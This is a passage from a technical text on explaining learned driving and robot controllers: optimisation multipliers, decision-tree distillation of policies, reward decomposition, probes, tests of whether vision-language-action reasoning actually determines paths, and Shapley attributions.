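With b = 3, this gives the accident's speed of 2 m/s. Stopping within 10 m would have required braking at 64/20 = 3.2 m/s². The braking limit explains why the controller issued a command of only 3.0 m/s².

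The multiplier of the braking limit is the slope of this formula at b = 3, which is 10/2 = 5. At that point, extra braking would lower the contact speed at a rate of 5 m/s per 1 m/s². The steering limit has a multiplier of zero because a vehicle braking in a straight line does not reach it.

| Braking limit | Contact speed predicted from the multiplier | Actual contact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
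| 3.1 m/s² | 1.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 3.2 m/s² | 1.0 m/s | 0 m/s |

A limit of 3.2 m/s² would have stopped the vehicle exactly where the person was. The multiplier predicts a contact at 1 m/s because it is accurate only for very small changes. If the controller minimized the square of the contact speed, which is proportional to the energy of the impact, the multiplier would be 20 and the prediction would be exact: 4 − 20 × 0.2 = 0. An explainer should therefore report which cost function a multiplier refers to. It should also solve the problem again with a different limit before stating what would have happened under that limit. Naagarajan and colleagues similarly re-solve the problem to test whether the active limit with the largest multiplier caused the command.

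The distance at which braking began also has a multiplier. It enters the problem as an equation (the starting distance equals 10 m), and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the multiplier of an equation can have either sign. Here, increasing the distance would lower the contact speed at a rate of 1.5 m/s per metre. The braking limit's larger figure of 5 does not mean that it mattered more, because that figure is per m/s² and the other is per metre. Multipliers also do not show which component was at fault, because that depends on what the specification required of each component.

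### When multipliers mislead

Suppose the tyres could also provide no more than 3 m/s² on that road surface. Both limits would then be active, and loosening either one alone would achieve nothing. The optimisation software could still assign the whole multiplier of 5 to the brakes or the tyres, or divide it between them. Naagarajan and colleagues list non-unique multipliers like these as one way their method fails. An explainer can detect the problem by loosening the active limits one at a time and then together.

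Some designs have no multiplier to report. In the greenhouse, the comfortable temperature range is a soft limit, so the controller may go outside it, but doing so adds a penalty to the objective it minimizes. The explainer then has to rely on re-solving the control problem.

Large controllers pose another difficulty. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, describe refinery operators who ask "why is the LP cutting feed rate?" (the LP is the linear optimisation that sets the controller's targets) and may switch off the whole controller if they get no satisfactory answer. A list of multipliers does not help much, because it does not show which adjustable quantity is holding which limit. Siang and O'Connor therefore split the multiplier of each limit j into contributions from the adjustable quantities i:

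λⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ[G⁻¹]ᵢⱼ

Here cᵢ is the cost of moving quantity i by one unit, and G describes how far each adjustable quantity moves each limited one. In the two-by-two example, the first limit has a multiplier of about −56.2, made up of −81.4 from the first quantity and +25.1 from the second, so the first quantity is mainly responsible for holding that limit. (The negative sign indicates an upper limit.) The same calculation could help with a robot that has many joints, if a linear model describes it well enough.

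Most readers also need multipliers translated. Naagarajan and colleagues combined them with a map of physical relationships and patterns from past data, then used a language model to put the result into words. They scored the explanations from 0 to 1 by comparing them with answers people had prepared. For the greenhouse, the full method scored 0.478 and multipliers alone scored 0.265, compared with 0.311 for LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple model around a single decision. Multipliers alone beat LIME in only one of the three applications, a chemical process, where they scored 0.389 against 0.356. The score probably understates their value because it measures resemblance to a full written answer. After two to three days of tuning for one application, the full method reached about 0.88. Experts rated its accuracy at 3.29 out of 5 on average, but agreed very little with one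 another.

### Copying a learned policy into a decision tree

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Many of these programs learn a value Q(s, a), the predicted total future reward if the system takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy. V(s) is the value of the action the policy would choose.

One way to explain such a policy is to train a decision tree to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for this purpose:

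1. The trained network controls a simulated system while VIPER records each situation and the network's action.
2. VIPER gives each situation the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is how much the worst possible action would cost there.
3. It draws a training set in proportion to these weights and fits a decision tree to it.
4. The tree takes control. VIPER records the situations that follow and labels each with the action the network would have taken.
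5. VIPER adds these to its data and repeats steps 2 to 4. In the end it keeps the tree that performed best in tests.

Step 4 is needed because a tree's small errors lead it into situations that the network would never have reached. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 simplified policies and found that imitation worked less well when the training data covered only situations the network had visited.

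The weights focus the tree's training on dangerous situations. Suppose V is 10 both on an empty road and in front of a person, but the worst action has a value of 9 on the empty road and −990 in front of the person. The weights are then 1 and 1,000, so VIPER draws a recording of the person a thousand times as often as one of the empty road.

A tree trained without weights can copy almost every action and still be useless. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a row of positions in which the best policy moves left until it reaches one position, then turns off to collect a large reward. A policy that always moves left differs from the best policy only at that position, yet earns nothing. Always moving right earns nearly as much as the best policy, from another reward at the far end, even though almost every action differs. The percentage of matching actions is therefore a poor measure of a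 surrogate model.

It is less certain that VIPER's weights produce smaller trees. On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a perfect score with the weights and 7,967 without them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the comparison on the original Atari version of the game and found that trees of the same size performed about as well with or without the weights. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports that VIPER and plain imitation perform similarly for small trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) accepts that VIPER's trees are smaller but reports that they do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. An engineer should try both versions and test the dangerous situations separately in each.

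A tree can also have faults that the network lacks. In a simpler version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks logical formulas to find a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. The original network did not fail in this case. The researchers added one node to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses in their model of the game.

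Anyone who used the first tree to explain the network would therefore have blamed the network for a fault it did not have. If the tree controls the system, its rules are an introspective explanation. If the network stays in control, the tree is only a surrogate model, and an investigator should compare the two on the recorded incident before relying on the tree.

### Boundaries that need too many rules

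Sheh and Monteath's example of the boundary y = x, which a decision tree breaks into a staircase of small rules, has a close parallel in braking. With a limit of 3 m/s², a vehicle has to brake fully once its stopping distance, v²/6, is as long as the distance to the person. On a graph of speed against distance, this boundary is a curve, and an ordinary decision tree has to approximate it with steps:

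| Distance to the person | Rule |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 m | Brake fully above 6.9 m/s |
| 6 to 8 m | Brake fully above 6.0 m/s |
| 4 to 6 m | Brake fully above 4.9 m/s |
| 2 to 4 m | Brake fully above 3.5 m/s |
| Under 2 m | Brake fully at any speed |

These rules are safe but imprecise. At 9.9 m and 7 m/s, the vehicle needs only 8.2 m to stop, yet the first rule already applies full braking. Narrower steps would be more accurate, but there would be more of them, and a reader would still have to guess that they were all based on stopping distance.

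Giving the tree a better input solves this problem. If the software calculates the stopping distance first, the tree needs only one rule: brake fully when the stopping distance is at least as long as the distance to the person. Similarly, for the boundary y = x, a tree that receives y − x as an input needs only one rule. An oblique tree also needs only one rule for the diagonal, because each branch can compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold. However, Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand.

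### Reward decomposition

A tree describes which action a policy takes in which situation, but not what the policy gains from it. Reward decomposition supplies this information for policies that learn values. The designers divide the reward R into named components c, such as safety, speed and comfort, and train the network to predict a separate value for each:

R(s, a) = Σ꜀ R꜀(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

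The system takes the action with the highest total value across the reward components. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) implements this with one network that has a separate output layer for each component, and displays the values as coloured bars.

Suppose that a learned policy had controlled the delivery vehicle's speed and had predicted these values 24 m from the person:

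| Detector's label | Action | Safety | Speed | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light debris | Keep speed | −2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Light debris | Brake | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Person | Keep speed | −200 | 6 | 0 | −194 |
| Person | Brake | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The explainer answers "Why did the vehicle keep its speed rather than brake?" by subtracting the second row from the first. Keeping speed scored 2 points lower than braking on safety, but 4 higher on speed and 1 higher on comfort, a net advantage of 3. With the correct label, it would have scored 200 points lower on safety, and the vehicle would have braked.

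This explanation is introspective about the choice of action, because the software actually added these numbers and compared the totals. But the individual values are predictions from a neural network. A safety value of 0 means that the network predicted no harm, but that prediction may be wrong, and the table doesn't show which sensor readings led to it.

Developers have to choose the components before training, and these must mean something to the person reading them. A passenger can understand "comfort" but not "squared jerk", which may be how an engineer calculates it. Leaving out a component can also hide the most important consideration. In a driving simulation by Septon and colleagues, the three components were changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. The vehicle lost 3 points if it crashed, and the run ended, but crashing had no component of its own. For a real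 vehicle, safety should always be a separate component.

A reader also can't infer a policy's priorities from the reward settings alone. In Septon and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, an ordinary pill earned 1 point and a captured ghost earned between 20 and 160. The policy trained with equal weights still concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contained so many of them. The predicted values reflect how often each reward occurs, so they are more informative than a list of rewards.

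Decomposition doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. Septon and colleagues found that learning in the driving simulation was comparable with and without it. The main drawback is that a manufacturer has to retrain an existing policy to add it.

### Policy summaries and alternative outcomes

Bars for one decision do not show how a policy behaves in general, and nobody can watch thousands of hours of driving. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir, selects a small number of situations that are worth watching. Its measure of importance is the difference in value between the best and worst available actions:

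importance(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Septon and colleagues recorded 2,000 runs of their driving simulation and selected the situations from them. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also skips situations that closely resemble those already chosen, so a summary doesn't show the same near miss several times.

Scoring a situation by the gap between its highest and lowest action values can give high scores to ordinary driving situations. If the car can always steer into a barrier, the gap is large even on an empty road. For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues instead subtracted the second-highest value from the highest, which measures how much worse the second-best action is than the best.

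Both formulas use the policy's values, so a wrong label can hide an important situation, just as it can when engineers use a planner's costs to select critical decisions. In the example above, the importance is 4 − 1 = 3 with the label "light debris" and 1 − (−194) = 195 with the label "person". Engineers can correct the labels in the recordings and recalculate the importance before selecting situations.

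Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, let viewers see what an alternative action would have led to. Their method, COViz, forces the simulated vehicle to take its second-best action once. It then lets the policy continue for k steps and displays the result alongside what the policy actually did. To choose situations for a summary, it compares the values of the two final states:

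importance(s) = |V(state after the chosen action and k steps) − V(state after the alternative and k steps)|

The result depends heavily on k, which Amitai and colleagues set to 7. If each step lasted 0.25 seconds, seven steps would cover 1.75 seconds. The delivery vehicle would travel from 24 m to 10 m in that time, so the display would end before the contact. The display would need 15 steps to include the contact.

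Forcing an action for only one step can also make the alternative look pointless. Braking for 0.25 seconds would reduce the speed from 8 to 7.25 m/s, after which the policy might keep going. Someone who asks "What if it had braked?" usually means braking until the danger has passed, so the explainer should be able to hold the alternative action for longer. However, Amitai and colleagues point out that outcomes at later steps depend increasingly on decisions other than the one in question.

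HIGHLIGHTS needs only recordings and values, whereas COViz also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Both can accompany reward bars, as they did in these two groups' user studies.

### When to use a readable controller

Instead of explaining a network, a manufacturer can replace it with a controller that people can read. The cost in performance varies greatly from task to task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves (final outcomes) and compared their average rewards. Higher is better, but only scores in the same row are comparable:

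| Simulated task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Swimming with a jointed body | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees roughly matched the networks on the simpler tasks and did better on the landing task, but they lost 44 per cent of the reward in running and 54 per cent in walking.

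Bastani and colleagues' tree scored only 4 per cent less than its network on HalfCheetah (4,014 against 4,189), but that network scored less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. The tree also had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read in full. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000, which Ringer and Tokic's tree easily exceeds even though it scores far below its network. A manufacturer should therefore compare a tree with the network it would replace, not with a pass mark.

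Reducing the size of a tree is risky because some rare decisions matter a lot, which is also why VIPER needs its weights. Ringer and Tokic removed the branches that the simulated system used least, but found that some rarely used branches were essential, so they measured the reward again after each round of cuts. On a version of the landing task, the tree earned 90 per cent of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52 per cent with 121 and 78 per cent with 32. These rewards varied widely between runs, so the rise between 121 and 32 leaves may partly be chance.

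The number of inputs helps predict whether a readable controller is feasible. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, it was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Simplified policies almost always matched the networks on classic control problems, but on average did not on simulated robots or Atari games. None solved Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers. Kohler and colleagues measured simplicity by running time and program size rather than by asking people, and a small neural network could be simpler than a decision tree when measured by program size.

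Engineers can also build a readable controller directly. *BASIL* (2025) describes a program that evolved a three-rule controller for a benchmark task, and reports that it was competitive with a neural network. Direct training avoids the sometimes severe loss of performance that comes from imitating a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree performs poorly when it cannot approximate the network well.

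Average reward does not measure how smoothly a controller works. A tree with fixed outputs can only switch between a limited number of commands, which in a delivery vehicle would feel like jerky braking. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which copies a pole-balancing network into a tree, therefore measures how far the pole strays from upright and how often the force changes direction. Bastani and colleagues put a linear formula, instead of a fixed output, in each leaf of one of their trees. With only three nodes, this tree balanced the pole perfectly. Using a close approximation of the physics, they proved that it returns the pole to upright from small deviations.

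These comparisons of trees and networks all come from simulations, so they do not show how much performance a readable controller would lose on a real vehicle. The case for a readable controller is strongest where there are few inputs and they already have meaningful names. Emergency braking is an example, since the decision depends on speed, distance and the braking limit, and one rule about stopping distance covers it. Before replacing a learned braking policy with such a rule, the manufacturer should compare the two on recorded emergencies as well as ordinary driving, because even a 1 m/s difference in contact speed would hardly affect the average over ordinary driving.

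## Explaining systems trained end to end

An end-to-end driving system uses one neural network to turn camera images into planned motion. Its developers train the whole network together, usually on recordings of human driving, and do not have to define what one stage passes to the next. If the delivery vehicle had used such a system, its event log would contain the images and a planned path down the lane at 8 m/s, but no "light debris" label, no person score of 0.31 and no costs of 4 and 6. An investigator could see that the vehicle kept going, but not whether the network had missed the person or had recognised them and planned badly.

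Some end-to-end networks score a set of candidate paths and select one, so an engineer can at least see the alternatives. But these scores are learned, and they don't show separately how much delay and driving over debris each counted against a path. Engineers can also use heat maps, which have the same weaknesses here as they do for detectors. To get more information, developers can add outputs, read the network's internal values, or train the network to give reasons in words.

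### Auxiliary outputs

Auxiliary outputs are results that the network produces in addition to the path, such as a list of detected objects or the predicted paths of other road users. Developers train them together with the path by minimising a combined error:

total error = path error + a × object error + b × prediction error

The weights a and b set how much the additional outputs count. This approach needs recordings with labelled objects, and developers have to choose the outputs before training.

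An auxiliary output explains the path only if the path depends on it. If the object list comes from a side branch, the network could output "person" with a score of 0.90 and still plan to drive on, because it calculates the path elsewhere. If the planning layers receive only the object list, a wrong label directly affects the path, and the list is part of an introspective explanation. But then anything missing from the list, such as a traffic warden's gesture, cannot influence the path. CW-Net, the planner from the first section that uses readable concepts in its driving decisions, is closer to the second design.

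### Probes

A probe tests whether a trained network contains a particular piece of information. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots during operation, describes the usual procedure. An engineer runs the network on recordings and stores the activations z, the intermediate values in each layer. The engineer then labels each moment with the property of interest, such as whether a person is in the lane, and fits a linear formula to predict that label:

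predicted label = w · z + b

If a probe detected the person 24 m from the delivery vehicle, information about the person had reached that layer and the failure probably came later. If it did not, the information might be absent or in a form that a linear formula cannot read. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies probes throughout the network, which can help locate where information disappears. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for the vehicle's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles.

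Unlike auxiliary outputs, probes do not require retraining, but they show only that information is present, not that the network uses it to plan. To test whether it does, an engineer has to change the activations and check whether the path changes. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracted readable concepts from end-to-end driving models and found that predictions often depended on learned correlations that were not necessarily causal. A modified model then chose safer paths and scored better on a driving benchmark, which is stronger evidence that a network uses the information than a probe alone provides.

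Sparse autoencoders do not require people to choose a property in advance. They re-express the activations as a small number of active features, which people then try to interpret. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained them on a single-camera path planner. A small additional network that used these features reduced errors in path selection by 3.44 per cent. The features therefore contained useful information, but the result does not show that the original planner relied on them.

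### Alpamayo-R1 from images to path

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and text and outputs movements, often with text as well. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model of this kind that gives a reason before it outputs a path:

1. The model receives images from two front cameras, the vehicle's recent movements and, optionally, a navigation instruction.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason outputs a short reason that links a driving decision to its causes, for example that the vehicle is moving slightly to the right to avoid construction barriers.
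3. A second network starts from random numbers and refines them in a few passes into accelerations and curvatures for 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. A formula for vehicle motion converts these into a path.

The whole process took 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, including 70 to produce the reason. NVIDIA also tested the model on city streets, where it drove without human intervention.

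In step 3, the second network has access to the internal values for both the images and the reason. The images can therefore affect the path without passing through the text, so the path does not have to depend on the reason, even though the reason comes first.

The training data is another reason for caution. People and AI models labelled 700,000 video segments, identifying each driving decision from the six seconds after it and looking for its causes in the two seconds before it. These labels explain what the recorded driver did, so a network trained on them learns to produce reasons that would suit a competent driver, which may not be the reasons for its own path.

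NVIDIA measured agreement between reasons and paths with a set of rules. Software converted each path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the behaviour described in the reason. A pair scored 1 if both speed and steering matched, and 0 if either did not or if the software could not interpret the reason. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 against reference answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning to reward different qualities in a small version of the model:

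| Training | Grade for the reason | Agreement with the path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| The same, plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

The increase to 0.85 is large, but the developers measured success with the same kind of rule they had used as a reward. A model can learn to satisfy a rule in ways that a person would not accept as agreement, so a separate check by people would be more convincing.

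### Plausibility, agreement and cause

A written reason can support three different claims about a path:

- The reason is plausible if it makes sense to someone who sees the scene.
- It agrees with the path if the vehicle does what the reason describes.
- It determined the path if a different reason would have led to a different path.

NVIDIA's results show that plausibility and agreement can move in opposite directions, since rewarding only good reasons raised their grade but lowered agreement.

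Agreement between the stated reason and the planned path does not show that the reason affected the path. Suppose an end-to-end version of the delivery vehicle gave the reason "keep the lane because only light debris is ahead". This would agree with a path that stays in the lane, but the network might keep its lane on every straight road, whatever reason it generated.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They trained a model to pass five consistency checks, including whether its description matched the scene and whether its path matched its justification. On about 20,000 German driving scenarios, 61.4 per cent of its outputs passed all five, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained for path accuracy. Its average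 path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m against 4.17 m. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check without using its written reasoning to calculate the path.

They also argue that any faithful reasoning must pass the checks. This holds only if each step that influences the next also makes sense to a reader. A network could act on a faulty inference, and its text would then be inconsistent even though it had determined the path.

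### Changing the reason

The direct test is to replace the reason, leave the images unchanged and see whether the path changes accordingly. If "keep the lane" becomes "stop for the person ahead", the new path should bring the car to a stop. The network's design may make this test unnecessary. In OmniDrive, for instance, the part that plans the path does not receive the reasoning text, so the text cannot determine the path.

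*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four driving models. It deleted each model's reason, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it, then measured the average distance between the old and new paths. For example, if the car continues at 8 m/s on one path and immediately brakes at 3 m/s² on the other, the two paths are 1.5, 6 and 13.3 m apart after 1, 2 and 3 seconds, an average of 6.9 m.

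Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also checked whether the original path ended on the side (left or right) mentioned in the original reason.

| Model and recordings | Effect of deleting the reason | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of blanking the cameras | Reason and path on the same side |
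|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's reasons agreed with its paths in about 90% of cases, but deleting a reason changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may produce both the words "turn left" and the turn itself. By contrast, Alpamayo-1.5's paths responded more to the content of the text but matched the stated side no more often than chance.

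The Alpamayo figures for left and right may understate agreement, because Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended. Many of the manoeuvres are small shifts around an obstacle, after which the vehicle returns to the middle of its lane. They also describe the Alpamayo-R1 they tested as trained without reinforcement learning, so its result does not contradict NVIDIA's score of 0.85. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning.

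Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are only weakly linked, because rewriting a decision had at most 19.46 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is severe, since a driving model without images has lost nearly all its information. A shift of 0.64 m could be a complete manoeuvre within a lane, but an average distance does not show whether the path moved in the direction the new reason described. A model may also sensibly disregard text that contradicts its cameras, but then the text did not determine the path.

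*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) did check the direction, using a simulated robot that grasps objects. Changing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", altered the robot's approach to the object by 0.1 mm on average. The gripper command differed in 18.8 per cent of the edited action sequences. Replacing the reason with gibberish had a larger effect on both measures, so the robot's movements depended more on the presence of normal text than on the action the text described.

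Other evidence is weaker. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that driving models planned almost as well without reasoning, but much worse without information about the vehicle's motion and route. As Manalu and colleagues point out, this compares models trained with and without reasoning, so it does not show whether the reasoning text affects the path any one model plans. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and found no change in its path, but they used only one scene. The 349 driving events in PhysicalAI-AV are better evidence that the text has some effect.

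### Changing the scene

A second test changes the images and lets the model produce a new reason and a new path. Manalu and colleagues removed objects that the models had given as reasons, along with their shadows and reflections. The new reasons no longer mentioned the missing objects, so the text responded to the scene. The path did not always change with the reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from moving right to moving left, but the path stayed almost the same.

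Foutter and colleagues instead added hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its written reason in 16.9 per cent of cases and in its path in 15.4 per cent, but in both together in only 4.6 per cent. The model trained on the consistency checks did so in 7.6 per cent. If each scene was run once, that is three scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and five for the other model, too few to show that the training helped. An AI model judged the responses, and none of the driving models had seen AI-generated images in training. Even so, the low scores for every model are a warning against relying on written reasons in rare emergencies.

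The change to the scene must be one that should lead to a different action if the stated reason controls the action. For the delivery vehicle, removing the person would be a poor test of "only light debris is ahead", because the vehicle should keep its lane on an empty road too. It is better to show the same person without the boxes. If the boxes caused the error, the new reason should mention a person and the new path should include braking. If only the reason changes, it did not control the path.

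### Separate components or joint training

Developers who keep separate components can build explanations from the signals those components already produce. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot guide dog. A detector supplied the type, distance and position of each obstacle, and a planner supplied the next points on the route. A language model turned these into phrases of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". Twelve participants, two of them blind or visually impaired, generally rated trust and satisfaction highest when the explanations covered both obstacles and the planned route and did not come too often.

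These ratings do not show that the explanations were true. A chair can be on the left without being the reason the robot moved right. Because the planner is a separate program, an engineer can test this by removing the chair from its map and planning the route again. Separate components make this check easier, but they do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

Supporters of end-to-end training argue that hand-designed connections between components limit what a system can learn. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that path errors fell by 11 per cent with a larger model, and by 14 per cent with 20 times as many training videos. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, adding written reasoning reduced the share in which the vehicle left the road from 17 to 11 per cent. However, the comparison was with another end-to-end model, so it supports training with written reasoning but does not show that end-to-end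 systems outperform those with separate components.

The goals of better driving and better explanations may also conflict. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning helps a robot when it shapes the network's internal representations during training, but can hinder the robot when it has to be produced as text before acting. In Alpamayo-R1, generating the text takes up about 70 per cent of the computing time. A manufacturer interested only in performance might therefore train a system with written reasons and then switch them off when the system is in use.

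Neither side has shown that its design is better overall. For a vehicle that investigators may have to examine, a reasonable compromise is to train the stages together but keep an object list that the planning layers must use. The manufacturer should then measure how much this restriction reduces performance.

### Requirements an end-to-end system can meet

The three explanation requirements for the delivery vehicle assumed a separate detector, planner and controller. An end-to-end system could meet some parts of them without changes:

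| Part of the requirement | End-to-end system with written reasons | Output to add before training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the passenger within 5 seconds | Yes, if the hardware is similar to NVIDIA's | None |
| Never name a wrong cause | Not supported by current evidence | Objects and decisions that the path depends on |
| Find image regions that kept the person score below 0.50 | No; it can only find regions that changed the path | A person score |
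| Find the kinds of load that cause missed people | Partly, from recordings in which the vehicle does not slow down | A person score, to find misses that did not affect the path |
| Give the debris penalty at which the planner would move over | No, because there is no such penalty | Candidate paths with separate costs |
| Identify the first component to depart from its specification | No, because perception and planning have no boundary | An object list with its own specification, such as recognition by 20 m |
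| Compare braking with the specified maximum | Yes, if a separate controller follows the path | None |

Asking the model hypothetical questions is no substitute for these outputs. Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 36.9 per cent of Chembu and colleagues' questions about causes in traffic scenes, less than the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing. Some of its errors may be answers in the wrong format, which counted as incorrect. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model used for comparison, scored 70.6 per cent, so training for driving may have weakened this ability. To find out what the vehicle would do if the person carried no boxes, an engineer should edit the images and run the model again.

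Until the manufacturer has shown in staged events that the model's reasons are reliable, the vehicle should tell the passenger only what it did and that the cause is not yet known. The speed record can confirm "The vehicle braked late", but "there was only light debris ahead" would repeat the error that led to the contact.

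## Using several methods on the same component

An engineer may apply another explanation method to a component to answer a different question or to check an earlier answer. For example, a heat map can show which part of the image kept the delivery vehicle's person score at 0.31, while a count of the training images may explain why the detector responds to that part as it does. To check whether the carried boxes affected the score as the heat map indicated, the engineer can paint over them and rerun the detector.

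When methods answer different questions about a component, their answers should stay separate, each next to its question, and differences between them are not a problem. When an engineer uses one method to check another, a difference means that at least one result is wrong or that the methods measured different things. The engineer has to find out which before using either result.

### One braking decision and two correct attributions

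Suppose a vehicle brakes if its camera or its lidar reports an obstacle, and both report one. The output is 1 if the vehicle brakes and 0 if it does not.

A simple attribution method removes one sensor's report at a time. Without the camera, the vehicle still brakes because of the lidar, so the camera's attribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The lidar's attribution is also 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among those who contributed to it. The explainer adds the sensors one by one in every possible order and averages what each adds. The camera raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first, and adds nothing if the lidar is already there:

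camera's Shapley value = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

The lidar's value is also 0.5. Both methods are right, but they measure different things. The zeros show that the vehicle would still have braked with one sensor removed, which matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the vehicle can tolerate a failed sensor. The Shapley values show how much credit each sensor should get for the braking. The average of the two results, 0.25, is not useful for either purpose, because removing one sensor does not change the output by 0.25, and two shares of 0.25 do not add up to the full output of 1.

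Reporting both results is useful, because each leaves open a possibility that the other excludes:

| Rule in the software | Effect of removing one sensor | Shapley value of each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0 | 0.5 |
| Brake only if both sensors report an obstacle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brake for another reason and ignore both sensors | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing report. The calculation above assumed that a removed sensor reports no obstacle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two other choices. An interventional calculation replaces the missing report with reports from other recordings, regardless of what the remaining sensor reports. A conditional calculation uses only reports that are consistent with the remaining sensor's report.

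The interventional and conditional calculations can give very different results. Suppose the software reads only the camera, the two sensors always agree, and one recording in ten contains an obstacle. With no information from either sensor, the expected output is 0.1, so when the vehicle brakes (an output of 1), there is 0.9 to divide between the sensors. The interventional calculation gives 0.9 to the camera and 0 to the lidar. The conditional calculation gives each sensor 0.45, because whenever the lidar detects an obstacle, the camera does too.

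An engineer who wants to know what the software uses therefore needs the interventional values. However, these values rely on combinations that never occur in the recordings, such as an obstacle that only the camera detects, and a neural network's output for them may be meaningless.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of conflicting explanations in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. To compare explanations, the interviewees mostly looked at which features were most important, their order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

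Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Four of them look only at the top features. For example, two methods might give these three regions as the most important for the delivery vehicle's person score:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carried boxes (lowered the score) | Carried boxes (raised the score) |
| 2 | Legs (raised) | Head (raised) |
| 3 | Head (raised) | Shadow (raised) |

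The four measures give very different impressions of this pair:

| Measure | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The region is in both lists | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | It also has the same rank | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both lists with the same direction | 1 of 3 |
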